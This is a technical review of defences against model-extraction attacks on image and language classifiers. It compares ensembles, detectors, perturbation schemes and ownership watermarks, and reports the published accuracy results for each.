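They tested an ensemble of five members on five image tasks, allowing the copier 50,000 queries and a copy with the same architecture as the members. They chose *λ_D* so that the original lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. These are the copies' accuracies when the copier used Knockoff Nets and received soft labels:

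| Task | Copier's queries | No defence | Ordinary ensemble | Adaptive Misinformation | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 90.2% | 88.0% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| Items of clothing (FashionMNIST) | Digits | 34.8% | 30.1% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 84.3% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 69.9% | 54.8% | 27.2% | 30.2% |

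The ordinary ensemble has five members and the same hash but no diversity loss. On four of the tasks it protected the original by less than five points, so switching between networks achieves little if they have not been trained to disagree. On Flowers-17 it provided 15 of the 40 points. That dataset has only 1,360 images, and networks trained on so little data probably differ more even without the diversity loss.

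The diverse ensemble did better than Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation on every task except Flowers-17, when Adaptive Misinformation was set to lower the original model's accuracy by the same amount. The gap was largest on MNIST, at 32 points.

The copies of the digit and flower classifiers were close to useless as products, but the CIFAR-10 copy reached 73% of the original's accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Georgia Tech's description of a high-accuracy copy as "almost impossible" to build. The CIFAR-10 result may even overstate how well the defence works. The unfamiliar pictures used in training came from Tiny Images, the parent collection of both CIFAR datasets, so the members had already trained on pictures similar to the copier's.

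The copier could not get around the ensemble by keeping only the top class of each answer, because the members disagree about the top class too. With these hard labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 55.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.3% to 28.7% on Flowers-17. Using a larger network for the copy didn't help either. It reached 67.5% on CIFAR-10, against 68.5% for the original network.

Kariyappa and colleagues also doubled the budget from 50,000 to 100,000 queries and saw little change, but this was a weak test. The copier stopped when it ran out of surrogate pictures, and the largest surrogate dataset had 70,000. The Flowers-17 copier used only 15,620 pictures of indoor scenes, so it never came near even the original budget.

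### Where the members agree

The ensemble did much less against Jacobian-based augmentation, in which the copier starts from a few real examples and changes them slightly. It lowered the copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 79.0% on MNIST, but only from 73.3% to 72.3% for the clothing classifier. It also changed almost nothing on the CIFAR tasks and Flowers-17, where the attack was already failing, with copies at 22%, 4% and 12% accuracy.

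Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this to the queries being altered versions of familiar images, on which the members' answers may not jump much. A slightly altered photograph of a shoe still looks like a shoe, and all five members have learned to recognise shoes. The hash probably weakens the defence further, because it is designed to send similar pictures to the same member. A copier who gradually alters one real image will therefore mostly be querying a single, smooth network.

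### Putting the behaviour into one network

An ensemble of five models takes five times the memory and at least five times the training of a single model. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained one network to do the same job. During training, they added a second network to simulate someone trying to copy the model. The owner can inspect this simulated copier, and so can calculate how each answer would change it and adjust the original model accordingly.

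The gradient-isolation loss, the "isolation" of the title, takes up the idea behind Prediction Poisoning, but the owner does the work in training and not each time a query arrives. Guo and colleagues train the original to give answers that turn a copy's gradient away from the correct one, by minimising

average over familiar pairs (*x*, *y*) of cos(*ỹ*ᵀ*G*, *y*ᵀ*G*).

Here *ỹ* is the original model's answer and *y* is the correct label, written as a list of probabilities. The matrix *G* records how each of the simulated copier's log-probabilities changes with its parameters.

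This loss uses familiar inputs, which the original is supposed to get right. If the original gave exactly the correct label, the two gradients would be identical and the cosine would be 1, the worst value. The loss therefore works against accuracy, and Guo and colleagues found that the training losses conflicted. They handled this with PCGrad, which compares the weight updates each loss would produce and, where two conflict, removes the part of one that opposes the other.

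The "induction" part uses unfamiliar inputs. If there is no gap between the copy's answers and the original's, a copier has nothing to learn. Guo and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*L*ig = average over unfamiliar *x* of Σ over *k* of *Cₖ*(*x*) · log( *Cₖ*(*x*) / *Vₖ*(*x*) ),

where *Cₖ* and *Vₖ* are the probabilities that the simulated copier and the original give to class *k*. Suppose the simulated copier's answer to a cat is 50% husky and 50% Pomeranian. If the original's answer is 90% and 10%, the gap is 0.51. If it is 55% and 45%, the gap is 0.005, and a copier would gain almost nothing from the query. Training adjusts the original to shrink this gap, and adds a penalty on the size of the gradient that the copier would compute from it.

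In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues never train the simulated copier. An untrained network usually gives fairly flat answers to everything, so the original probably learns something close to the flat answers that outlier exposure teaches. Guo and colleagues also tried training the copier and the original against each other. With one setting, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 79.6% with no defence. With another, the copy's accuracy fell to 40.4%, but the original's fell to 65.0%.

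### What the single network achieved

Guo and colleagues compared their method with the earlier defences on four tasks, again with Knockoff Nets and 50,000 queries. The original lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points of accuracy. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy with soft labels and then with hard labels:

| Task | Copier's queries | No defence | Diverse ensemble | Adaptive Misinformation | Isolation and Induction |
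|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 99.4 / 98.8% | 98.9 / 97.4% | 98.6 / 97.1% | 89.0 / 95.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Letters and digits | 71.6 / 58.0% | 21.4 / 15.9% | 20.8 / 14.2% | 20.1 / 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.6 / 69.6% | 72.3 / 62.3% | 75.3 / 63.1% | 69.5 / 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.9 / 27.4% | 43.8 / 20.5% | 24.1 / 16.0% | 9.7 / 22.0% |

The single network has the lowest figure in seven of the eight comparisons. But a copier can always reduce soft labels to hard ones, so the fairer measure of a defence is the higher of its two figures. On CIFAR-100, the higher figure is 22.0% for Isolation and Induction and 24.1% for Adaptive Misinformation, a difference of only 2.1 percentage points.

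The same weakness is clearer in a second set of experiments, which used a different network design, VGG-16. For CIFAR-10, the defence cut the copy's accuracy from 82.4% to 15.2% with soft labels (the full set of class probabilities), but only from 78.2% to 66.4% with hard labels (the top class alone). Most of the protection came from the probabilities, and the top class was still useful for training a copy.

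Guo and colleagues also tested the two parts of their defence separately on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. Induction, which trains the model on unfamiliar inputs, lowered the copy's accuracy by only 1.2 points on its own. Isolation alone lowered it by 4.3 points, and the two together lowered it by 10.

The clearest advantage of Isolation and Induction is speed. It uses a single network with no extra modules, so it answers as fast as an undefended network, while the other defences took between 2 and 25 times as long in timed runs. The diverse ensemble should be nearly as fast in principle, since only one member answers each query and the hash adds about 2.5% to the computation for CIFAR-10. But when queries arrived in batches, its published code ran every member on the whole batch. Isolation and Induction is slower to train, taking 12 times as long as an undefended network, compared with 9 times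 for the ensemble and 3.5 times for Adaptive Misinformation. Guo and colleagues consider the extra training time worthwhile for a service that trains once and then answers millions of queries.

### Later designs

Other groups have since built the difference in behaviour into the structure of one network. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds small classifiers at several depths, so that an input can leave the network before passing through every layer. It leaves at the first classifier whose top probability exceeds a threshold. Training makes the early classifiers uncertain about familiar inputs, which continue to deeper layers, and confident about unfamiliar ones, which leave early with an answer based on crude features. The existing layers stay frozen and the added classifiers amount to about 0.5% of the parameters, so an owner can add the defence to a model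 that is already trained.

The separation was far from complete, as about 55% of a copier's generated queries left at the first exit. When a copier queried a bird classifier with pictures of general objects, the defence still reduced the copy's accuracy from 55.5% to 15.3% with soft labels and from 31.3% to 16.0% with hard labels. Against generated queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence was again much weaker with hard labels. The copy's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 53.9% with soft labels, but only from 84.7% to 76.5% with hard ones.

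*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the idea beyond images, to graph neural networks, which work on linked data such as social networks. Noise added to one item in a graph spreads to its neighbours, so defences designed for images can make answers to ordinary customers much worse. Wen and colleagues leave the original model's parameters unchanged and add learned disturbances between its layers. A gate compares the structure of each incoming graph with learned examples of normal ones, and strengthens the disturbances as the graph looks less familiar. They report copies up to 17% less accurate than under earlier defences. The gate has much the same role as the detector in Adaptive Misinformation, but it acts inside the network rather than on the finished answer.

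### Close queries and large budgets

Guo and colleagues concede that copying is "generally inevitable" if the copier's data are close enough to the original model's task and the budget is sufficient, because the original must still serve its customers. The same holds for the ensemble, whose members must agree on the kinds of queries customers send. Later tests are relevant to both conditions, and they suggest that the data need not be very close to the task.

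The MNIST results show how much closeness matters. In the ensemble's first test, the copier sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, and the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 90.2% to 51.3%. When Guo and colleagues tested the same defence with handwritten letters as queries, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 99.4% to 98.9%. They used a different network, so the comparison is not exact, but the letters are the likelier reason. They consist of the same pen strokes as digits, and some, such as O, are nearly the same shapes. A copier could easily think of using them. (The ensemble's figures in the comparison in *D-ADD* are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so they are not a further test.)

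In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that a copier's queries will be unfamiliar "increasingly unreliable" and train without it. They keep a simulated copier, but feed it cropped, tilted and recoloured versions of the familiar images and train it alongside the original model. They do this for three networks of different designs and return the average of their answers, whereas Kariyappa and colleagues switch between networks. When the copier used generated queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 40.7% with soft labels and from 84.7% to 71.0% with hard labels.

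The number of queries also matters. The ensemble and Isolation and Induction were tested with 50,000 queries, or at most 100,000, while a copier who generates images may send millions. *Model-Guardian* (2025) tests both defences against seven such methods, with 20 million queries for CIFAR-10. Against the method of Truong and colleagues, the copy reached 88.1% with no defence, 83.7% with the ensemble and 78.7% with Isolation and Induction. Against the strongest of the seven, the figures were 94.0%, 89.3% and 86.7%. The tests were run to introduce a rival defence, so there was little reason to tune the older ones, but all the copies were good enough to use.

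This result is surprising because generated images are about as unfamiliar as queries get, so the defences should work best against them. One possible explanation is that 20 million answers are enough to learn the ensemble, which is a fixed function of the image, however irregular. This is especially plausible when the generator keeps searching for images that the copy still gets wrong. Another is that both defences were trained on real pictures of other things, and their behaviour may not extend to images that resemble no photograph.

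## How defenders generate the unfamiliar inputs

A company doesn't know what queries a copier will send, so it has to train its model on stand-ins. For example, it can train a dog-breed classifier to give useless answers to pictures of cats, but a copier may send pictures of furniture or the output of an image generator. The defence works only if what the model learns from the stand-ins generalises to the copier's real queries.

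### Where the stand-ins come from

| Stand-ins | Main cost to the owner | Copier they most resemble |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset of other things | Longer training | One who sends surrogate data |
| Altered versions of the owner's training examples | Little, since the owner already has the data | One who has a few real examples and changes them |
| Images from a ready-made generator | Running the generator | One who uses a similar generator |
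| Queries from a simulated attack on the owner's model | Carrying out a whole attack | One who uses the same attack |

Outlier exposure and the diverse ensemble both use existing datasets, which are free to download but slow to train on. In *SAME*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured 1,563 seconds to train an original model with outlier exposure and 2,015 seconds for a diverse ensemble, against 170 seconds under their own defence, which needs no unfamiliar data. Outlier exposure and the ensemble also reduced the original model's accuracy by between two and three percentage points.

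Altered training examples stay close to what customers send, so they are poor stand-ins for random noise or pictures of furniture. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses them to represent difficult customer queries instead of copiers' queries. The method shifts each training image in small steps towards a version that is harder for the original model, while a second term keeps the images varied. The service adds random noise to every query, using a small network that learns what noise suits each image. Training keeps the original model accurate on the harder images despite the noise but does not protect its answers to other inputs, so a copier's queries should get unreliable answers. Wang and colleagues report that this lowered copy accuracy by up to 35%, without any guess about what the copier would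 send.

A ready-made generator can supply as many unfamiliar images as the owner wants. Luan and colleagues used one for Dynamic Neural Fortresses, the network with early exits, and labelled the images with the answers from the network's first exit.

An owner can imitate a copier most closely by simulating an attack, copying its own model with a published method and keeping the queries. This can take a lot of computation, since the method of Truong and colleagues needs millions of queries, though the owner pays no fee for them. However, the queries imitate only the method used.

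### How Model-Guardian detects generated queries

*Model-Guardian* combines a simulated attack with images from two ready-made generators. Its detector estimates whether a query is synthetic, whereas earlier detectors estimate whether it is unlike the training data. This approach relies on the assumption that customers send real photographs, while a copier without data has to generate images. Image generators enlarge small grids of numbers into pictures, which leaves unnatural traces, called artefacts, whatever the picture shows. A detector of this kind has no basis for flagging a copier who sends real photographs, and it may flag a customer who submits a generated picture.

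The developers built three training sets, each with 20,000 synthetic images and 20,000 real ones of similar subjects. For the first, they ran Truong and colleagues' attack on a model of their own, then fed random numbers to the generator that the attack had trained. For the second, they used ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. For the third, they used ADM, a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

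A detector trained directly on these images caught 97% of the queries from Truong and colleagues' method, which had supplied part of its training data, but only 57% to 79% of those from six other query-generating methods. It had apparently learned patterns specific to particular generators.

The developers therefore converted each picture *x* into a gradient before showing it to the detector. They passed the picture through a fixed network *M*, added up its outputs and calculated

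*g* = ∂ sum(*M*(*x*)) / ∂*x*,

which records how much the total would change if each pixel changed slightly. Pixels that hardly affect the network's output nearly disappear from *g*, and much of the picture's subject disappears with them. For *M* they chose the discriminator of another GAN, StyleGAN, which had learned to spot fake pictures of bedrooms. These are the detection rates for single queries:

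| What the detector receives | Queries from Truong and colleagues' method | Queries from six other methods | Real images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 97.4% | 56.9–79.2% | 8.0% |
| Gradients from an ordinary classifier | 96.4% | 65.1–85.2% | 5.8% |
| Gradients from the StyleGAN discriminator | 98.4% | 91.5–97.2% | 4.1% |

Across the seven methods, gradients from an ordinary classifier raised the average detection rate by about 6 points, and gradients from the discriminator raised it by 22. So most of the improvement came from using a network that had already learned to find flaws in generated images.

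The finished system has three detectors, one for each training set, and treats a query as suspicious if any of them flags it. Converting a 256-by-256-pixel picture takes 0.077 seconds.

### How its answers depend on the user's record

An unflagged query gets the original's true answer. For a flagged one, the service adds the same number *r* to the probability of every class and rescales the total to 1:

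*p″ᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *r*) / (1 + *k r*),

where *k* is the number of classes. With ten classes and *r* = 0.5, the value used in the main test of this step, an answer of 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" becomes 23% "cat", 10% "dog" and about 8% for each of the other classes. The order of the classes doesn't change, so a customer whose picture the detector flags by mistake still gets the right label. A copier who keeps only the top class also gets it, and the developers tested only copiers who trained on the probabilities.

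The service also counts each user's queries. Once a user has sent 50,000, it cuts off access if more than half were suspicious.

On CIFAR-10, the seven methods produced copies with 35% to 94% accuracy when the original was undefended. When Model-Guardian protected it, the copies reached 10.6% to 14.9%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The best copy's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 9.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.6% to 14.4% on ImageNet. The original lost no accuracy on any of the three datasets.

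These results depend mostly on cutting off the copier's access. When the developers removed the altered probabilities and kept the detector, copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 14% to 19% in tests of five copying methods. When they removed the detector and altered every answer, the copies reached 26% to 62%. A copier who loses access after 50,000 queries has used 0.25% of a 20-million-query budget, and methods that start from random noise learn little from so few queries. The rival defences in the same comparison, including the diverse ensemble, let the copier use the whole budget, so much of Model-Guardian's lead over them comes from closing the account.

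With the detector trained directly on pictures, a copy made by the DFMS method reached 48.6%. This is hard to explain, because that detector flagged 61% of DFMS queries, which should have been enough to trigger the cut-off. Perhaps it flagged fewer of them early in the attack than late.

The developers concede that the system can't resist copiers who spread their queries over several accounts. Four hundred accounts with 50,000 queries each would supply the full 20 million, although the copier would still receive altered probabilities. A copier could also send one real photograph for every generated image. This would keep the flagged share at about half but double the number of queries.

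### MisGUIDE and a detector that needs no stand-ins

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, had already built a defence against generated queries without training it on any. Their detector is a vision transformer, a type of image network, that had first learned from a large public collection of photographs. They trained it further on the original's own training data, then used it to convert each training image into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the picture. For each class *c* they recorded the average embedding *μ_c* and the covariance matrix Σ*_c*, which describes how the embeddings vary around that average. The suspicion score of a query with embedding *e* is

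min over *c* of (*e* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ*_c*⁻¹ (*e* − *μ_c*).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class's examples vary little. A query far from every class is suspicious regardless of how it was produced.

A flagged query gets a random answer with probability *p* and the true answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose *p* = 0.7 as a compromise, because some flagged queries come from customers. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the accuracy of a copy made by Truong and colleagues' method from 88.4% to 22.5%. With a newer method, DisGUIDE, the copy's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 24.3% using soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% using hard labels. Hard labels don't help the copier much because a random answer usually changes the top class. The defence also lowered the original model's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.8%, a much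 larger drop than Model-Guardian causes.

Gurve and colleagues also tested Adaptive Misinformation against Truong and colleagues' method, and the copy reached only 14.0% accuracy. In Model-Guardian's tests of the same defence and attack, it reached 82.0%. The most likely reason is that the detector's threshold differed. Adaptive Misinformation reduced the original's accuracy to 77.2% in Gurve and colleagues' test and to 94.6% in Model-Guardian's. Neither copy accuracy alone is a good measure of the defence, because an owner can get almost any copy accuracy by misleading enough customers.

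MisGUIDE's detector, when used as a classifier, gets 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is better than the model it protects. An owner with such a detector would probably rather sell access to it than to the protected model.

### Whether training on one set carries over to others

The best evidence that training on stand-ins carries over to a copier's actual queries comes from the diverse ensemble, whose members disagreed about those queries even though they had been trained to disagree only about stand-ins. This evidence is stronger when the stand-ins and the queries are less alike. For the digit classifier, Kariyappa and colleagues trained the members to disagree about Japanese characters, and the copier sent pictures of clothing. These have little in common, so something general must have carried over. The flower classifier was an easier test, with ImageNet photographs as stand-ins and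 indoor scenes as queries. The CIFAR tests are the least informative, because the stand-ins and the queries came from the same parent collection.

Xie and colleagues tested the same idea with other pairs and got worse results. They used outlier exposure and the diverse ensemble as detectors, taking disagreement among the ensemble's members as a sign of a copier. The stand-ins were Japanese characters for MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet for CIFAR-10. Each cell shows how often a random query from the copier looked more suspicious than a random query from a customer, so guessing would score 50%:

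| Task | Copier's queries | Outlier exposure | Diverse ensemble | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Altered real digits | 58.7% | 66.1% | 93.3% |
| MNIST | Digits from another collection | 91.8% | 86.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Generated images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered real photographs | 74.5% | 73.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 74.0% | 80.4% | 97.6% |

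On MNIST, training on Japanese characters was enough to detect every generated image but helped little with slightly altered digits. On CIFAR-10, the substitute images worked poorly against all three kinds of query. The ensemble would have flagged half of the customers' photographs in order to catch 95% of the generated images.

The two groups' findings are compatible because they compared different things. Kariyappa and colleagues showed that the members of their ensemble disagreed more than ordinary networks did on the same unfamiliar pictures. Xie and colleagues compared the members' disagreement on a copier's pictures with their disagreement on a customer's. Training can increase disagreement while the members still agree on many of the copier's pictures as closely as they do on a customer's. The defence needs disagreement to be much higher on the copier's pictures, and on CIFAR-10 the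 difference was small.

SAME, the defence that Xie and colleagues proposed, learns only from familiar images, as MisGUIDE's detector does. They train a network to restore training images after hiding parts of them, and a second classifier to label the restored versions. The suspicion score is

*S*(*x*) = *α* ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − *α*) ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*aux(*x̂*)‖²,

where *x̂* is the restored picture, *F* the original and *F*aux the second classifier. An unfamiliar picture tends to come back badly restored. A slightly altered familiar one is easy to restore, but the two classifiers tend to disagree about it.

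SAME did at least as well as the others in all six comparisons, but its almost perfect separation of two collections of handwritten digits is worrying, because a digit classifier's customers would send images like those in both. It might also mistake a customer with a different scanner for someone copying the model. On CIFAR-10, it would have had to flag 44% of customers' photographs to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 queries.

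The clearest failure on new image generators came from a version of the Model-Guardian detector trained directly on images, which missed between a fifth and two fifths of the queries from methods outside its training data. In its developers' tests on batches of 50 images, the finished version recognised 98% of batches from seven GANs and 97% from six diffusion models, while an earlier detector, FDINet, recognised 91% and 81%. However, Model-Guardian had trained on one generator of each type, and the diffusion models in the test date from 2021 and 2022. Newer generators may leave fainter traces. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) reports that queries from a pre-trained diffusion model evaded detectors that use only the distribution of queries, and that tracking the sequence of a user's queries worked better.

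## The case for planted queries that expose a copy

The defences described so far have to work on queries that the owner can't foresee. An owner who wants to expose copies rather than spoil them can choose the unfamiliar inputs and keep them secret until it tests a suspect. Suppose a company trains its dog classifier to label dozens of abstract paintings with random breeds. A rival's classifier could match one of these labels by luck, but if it matches dozens, it almost certainly learned them from the original. Google's test of Bing relied on the same reasoning.

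Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call such ownership checks a weak form of protection, because the owner must already suspect a model and have some access to it. The checks can't detect a copy that is used only in private. But they don't require the owner to tell copiers from customers, and they can expose even an excellent copy.

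### How many matches are enough

With planted answers, the owner can calculate how often an independently trained model would pass the test by luck. If the model has *m* classes and the owner drew each target answer at random, the chance of at least *k* matches in *n* test queries is

Σ from *i* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *i*) · (1/*m*)^*i* · (1 − 1/*m*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *n*.

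With ten classes and 20 test queries, an independent model should match two of the planted answers on average, and it will match nine or more with probability about 0.00006. A longer test can detect a copy that repeats a smaller share of the planted answers. With 100 queries, the probability of 24 or more chance matches is about 0.00004, so the copy has to repeat only 24% of the answers rather than 45%. More classes also make chance matches rarer. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) calculate in *DAWN* that with 256 classes and 70 queries, the owner could accept an 80% error rate and still keep the chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴.

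This calculation is safe because the owner draws each label at random. An independent classifier that answered "beagle" to every abstract painting would still match only the paintings for which the owner drew "beagle", about one in ten.

The test fails if the owner uses the answer that the original gives naturally. Many dog classifiers may label a cat with pointed ears a husky, so their agreement is not evidence of copying. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, measured this kind of agreement between language models that answer questions about a paragraph. They trained five models on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and compared the answers by word overlap, scored from 0 to 100. The models scored 90.4 on real questions and 41.2 on paragraphs and questions made of random words, so nonsense reduced their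 agreement but did not remove it. If independent classifiers agreed on 40% of an owner's odd pictures, one of them would match nine or more out of 20 with probability 0.40, not 0.00006.

The calculation also fails if the owner picks the test after seeing the suspect model. Szyller and colleagues point out that anyone with access to two models can search for inputs on which they differ, record one model's answers and present them as a planted mark. To prevent this, they have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance on a time-stamped public board. The commitment hides the test queries from outsiders and stops the owner from swapping them later. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment for a trusted judge, who sends the queries to the suspect model and counts the matches.

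### Training the original on secret inputs

The most direct way to plant an answer is to add it to the original model's training data. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random class label, such as "automobile". They mixed two of these images into every batch of ordinary training pictures, either from the start or after the network had learned its task.

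The marked networks gave the planted answer for all 100 images. Unmarked networks gave it for 7% of the images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, close to the rates expected by chance. Large networks have room to memorise a hundred exceptions, so the planted answers had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, which went from 93.4% to 93.8% or 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 73.7% or 73.6% on CIFAR-100.

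Adi and colleagues designed this method to catch a customer who receives the network itself and passes it on without permission, perhaps after training it a little further. Such a network contains the planted answers from the start. Someone who copies a model through its answers trains a new network, using queries that don't include the abstract images.

### Answering a few live queries wrongly

An owner can get around this by planting marks in the answers to the copier's own queries. Szyller and colleagues built DAWN to do this inside the query service, without retraining the original model. The service combines each query with a secret key, computes a hash and changes the answer if the hash falls below a cut-off. To change an answer, it shuffles the highest class probabilities into an order set by another part of the hash. As with the diverse ensemble's hash, a repeated query always gets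 the same answer. The service records the wrong answers, and if the copier trains on them, the copy memorises them.

DAWN changes fewer than 0.5% of answers. Clients send different queries, so each receives a different set of wrong answers, which lets the owner trace a copy to the client that made it. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports DAWN's results against a copier who started from a few real examples and altered them. The copies matched 100% of the recorded wrong answers on handwritten digits and 98% on traffic signs.

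Krishna and colleagues tested the idea on language tasks, changing only 0.1% of answers. The originals were versions of BERT, a language network that Google had trained on general text. One judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and another found the answer to a question in a paragraph. The copiers queried both with text from Wikipedia, in which they had replaced some words or added nonsensical questions. The table gives the share of planted answers that the copies repeated, depending on how many passes they made through their training data:

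| Task | Copy with no planted answers | Planted, 3 passes | Planted, 10 passes | Marked copy's task score after 3 / 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, soft labels | 2.8% | 52.8% | 87.2% | 77.3% / 76.8% |
| Sentence pairs, hard labels | 1.0% | 55.1% | 94.6% | 76.3% / 75.9% |
| Questions about a paragraph | 0.0% | 5.7% | 74.7% | 86.3 / 84.8 (word overlap) |

The copier of the sentence-pair model sent 392,702 queries, so the owner would have about 393 planted answers. Even if an independent model matched a third of them, as it would by guessing among three classes, it would match only about 131. The copy trained for three passes matched about 207, eight standard deviations more. The question-answering copy is harder to identify because it repeated only about five of 88 planted answers after three passes. Longer training made the copies memorise the planted answers but also made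 them slightly worse at their task, so a copier has no reason to train for longer.

The control copies imitated the same originals without the planted answers, so they usually gave the original's true answer, which by design was never the planted one. A model built independently would probably give the planted answer somewhat more often than they did.

This scheme picks queries at random from everything the service receives, so it doesn't depend on copiers' queries being unfamiliar. One drawback is that honest customers get the same share of wrong answers as copiers. Another is that the copier has a complete list of the possible test queries, because it wrote them all.

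### Why a copy may not inherit the mark

An owner who plants answers in secret inputs avoids both problems, but then has to get the answers into the copy. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the difficulty with a network small enough to write out. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner also wants it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which no customer would ever send. This network does both:

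*y* = *σ*( *R*(*x*₁) + 2*R*(*x*₂) − *R*(*x*₂ + 2) + 1 ).

*R* replaces negative numbers with 0, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. The answer is "yes" when the total is above 0. For ordinary inputs, the total simplifies to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, as it should. When *x*₂ is −1, the total is *x*₁, and the answer is "yes".

A copier who sends only ordinary numbers ends up with roughly

*y* = *σ*( 0.96*R*(*x*₁) + 1.08*R*(*x*₂) − 1 ).

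This is a good copy for every input a customer might send. But when *x*₂ is −1, the total is at most −0.04, so the copy answers "no" and loses the mark. The original's ordinary answers didn't show what it would do at −1.

A copy trained on cats can recognise dogs because the original apparently uses the same features for both, but a memorised answer to an abstract painting need not depend on those features. Jia and colleagues looked for this separation in a digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons that they had trained to misclassify digits with a small white square in the corner. The marked digits activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits, and mostly different ones. This explains why planting a mark hardly affects the original's accuracy, and why a copy can lack the mark even if the copier did not try to remove it.

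### Tying the mark to the main task

Jia and colleagues train the network to use the same features for marked and ordinary inputs. They take images from one class, or from a different dataset, add a small trigger such as a white square, and label them with a target class they clearly don't belong to. During training, they push the network's internal representations of these marked images towards those of real images from the target class.

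The measure they use is the soft nearest neighbour loss. For each image *i*, it compares the distances to images in the same group (marked or real) with the distances to all images:

SNNL = −average over *i* of log( Σ over *j* in *i*'s group of e^(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/*T*) / Σ over all *j* of e^(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/*T*) ).

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the representations of images *i* and *j*, both sums exclude *i*, and *T* sets how much nearby images count. The value is low when marked and real images form separate clusters, and high when the clusters overlap. The training loss is the usual classification loss minus *κ* times the sum of this measure over the network's layers, so mixing the clusters lowers the loss. A larger *κ* makes the mark more durable but the original model less accurate.

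They tested this against a demanding copier, who knew the original's architecture and had its training inputs without their labels. Such a copier never needs to send anything unfamiliar. These are the shares of marked inputs for which the copies gave the planted answer, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models:

| Task | Ordinary mark | Entangled mark | Original's accuracy, ordinary / entangled |
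|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 99.0% / 98.9% |
| Items of clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 90.5% / 90.3% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 98.1% / 97.5% |
| Items of clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 91.6% / 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 85.8% / 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 54.1% / 53.9% |

On average, the copies kept 38.39% of the entangled marks and 5.77% of the ordinary ones. The method did worst on the harder photographic tasks, partly because the mark was weak even before copying. The original CIFAR-10 model gave the planted answer for only 25.7% of marked images. Results also varied a lot between runs, but an owner could reduce this uncertainty by making a few copies of the model before deploying it.

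Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, propose how a mark can reach a copy whose maker never sends the trigger. They found that a marked network also gave a raised probability for the target class to test images somewhat similar to the trigger. The copier's queries include many such images. From the slightly raised probabilities, the copy learns that the target class becomes more likely as an image gets closer to the trigger, and it extends this trend to the trigger itself.

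Their own method produces the trend without any retraining. The service measures the similarity *s* between a query's features and those of the secret triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and mixes the original's class scores with typical scores for the target class:

mixed scores = (1 − *s*^*α*) · original scores + *s*^*α* · target scores.

It also switches the top class to the target class with probability *s*^*β*, so that a copier who keeps only hard labels still picks up the trend. Both exponents are greater than 1, so the answers to queries unlike the trigger hardly change.

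In Xu and colleagues' tests with Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, 65.0% of the planted answers reached the copy with soft labels and 47.8% with hard labels. For entangled marks, the rate fell from 39.9% with soft labels to 8.9% with hard ones. But on bird species, MEA-Defender, an earlier method whose triggers are splices of ordinary images, rose from 69.4% to 97.6%. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' argument that earlier marks must fail with hard labels because the top class leaves no room for extra information.

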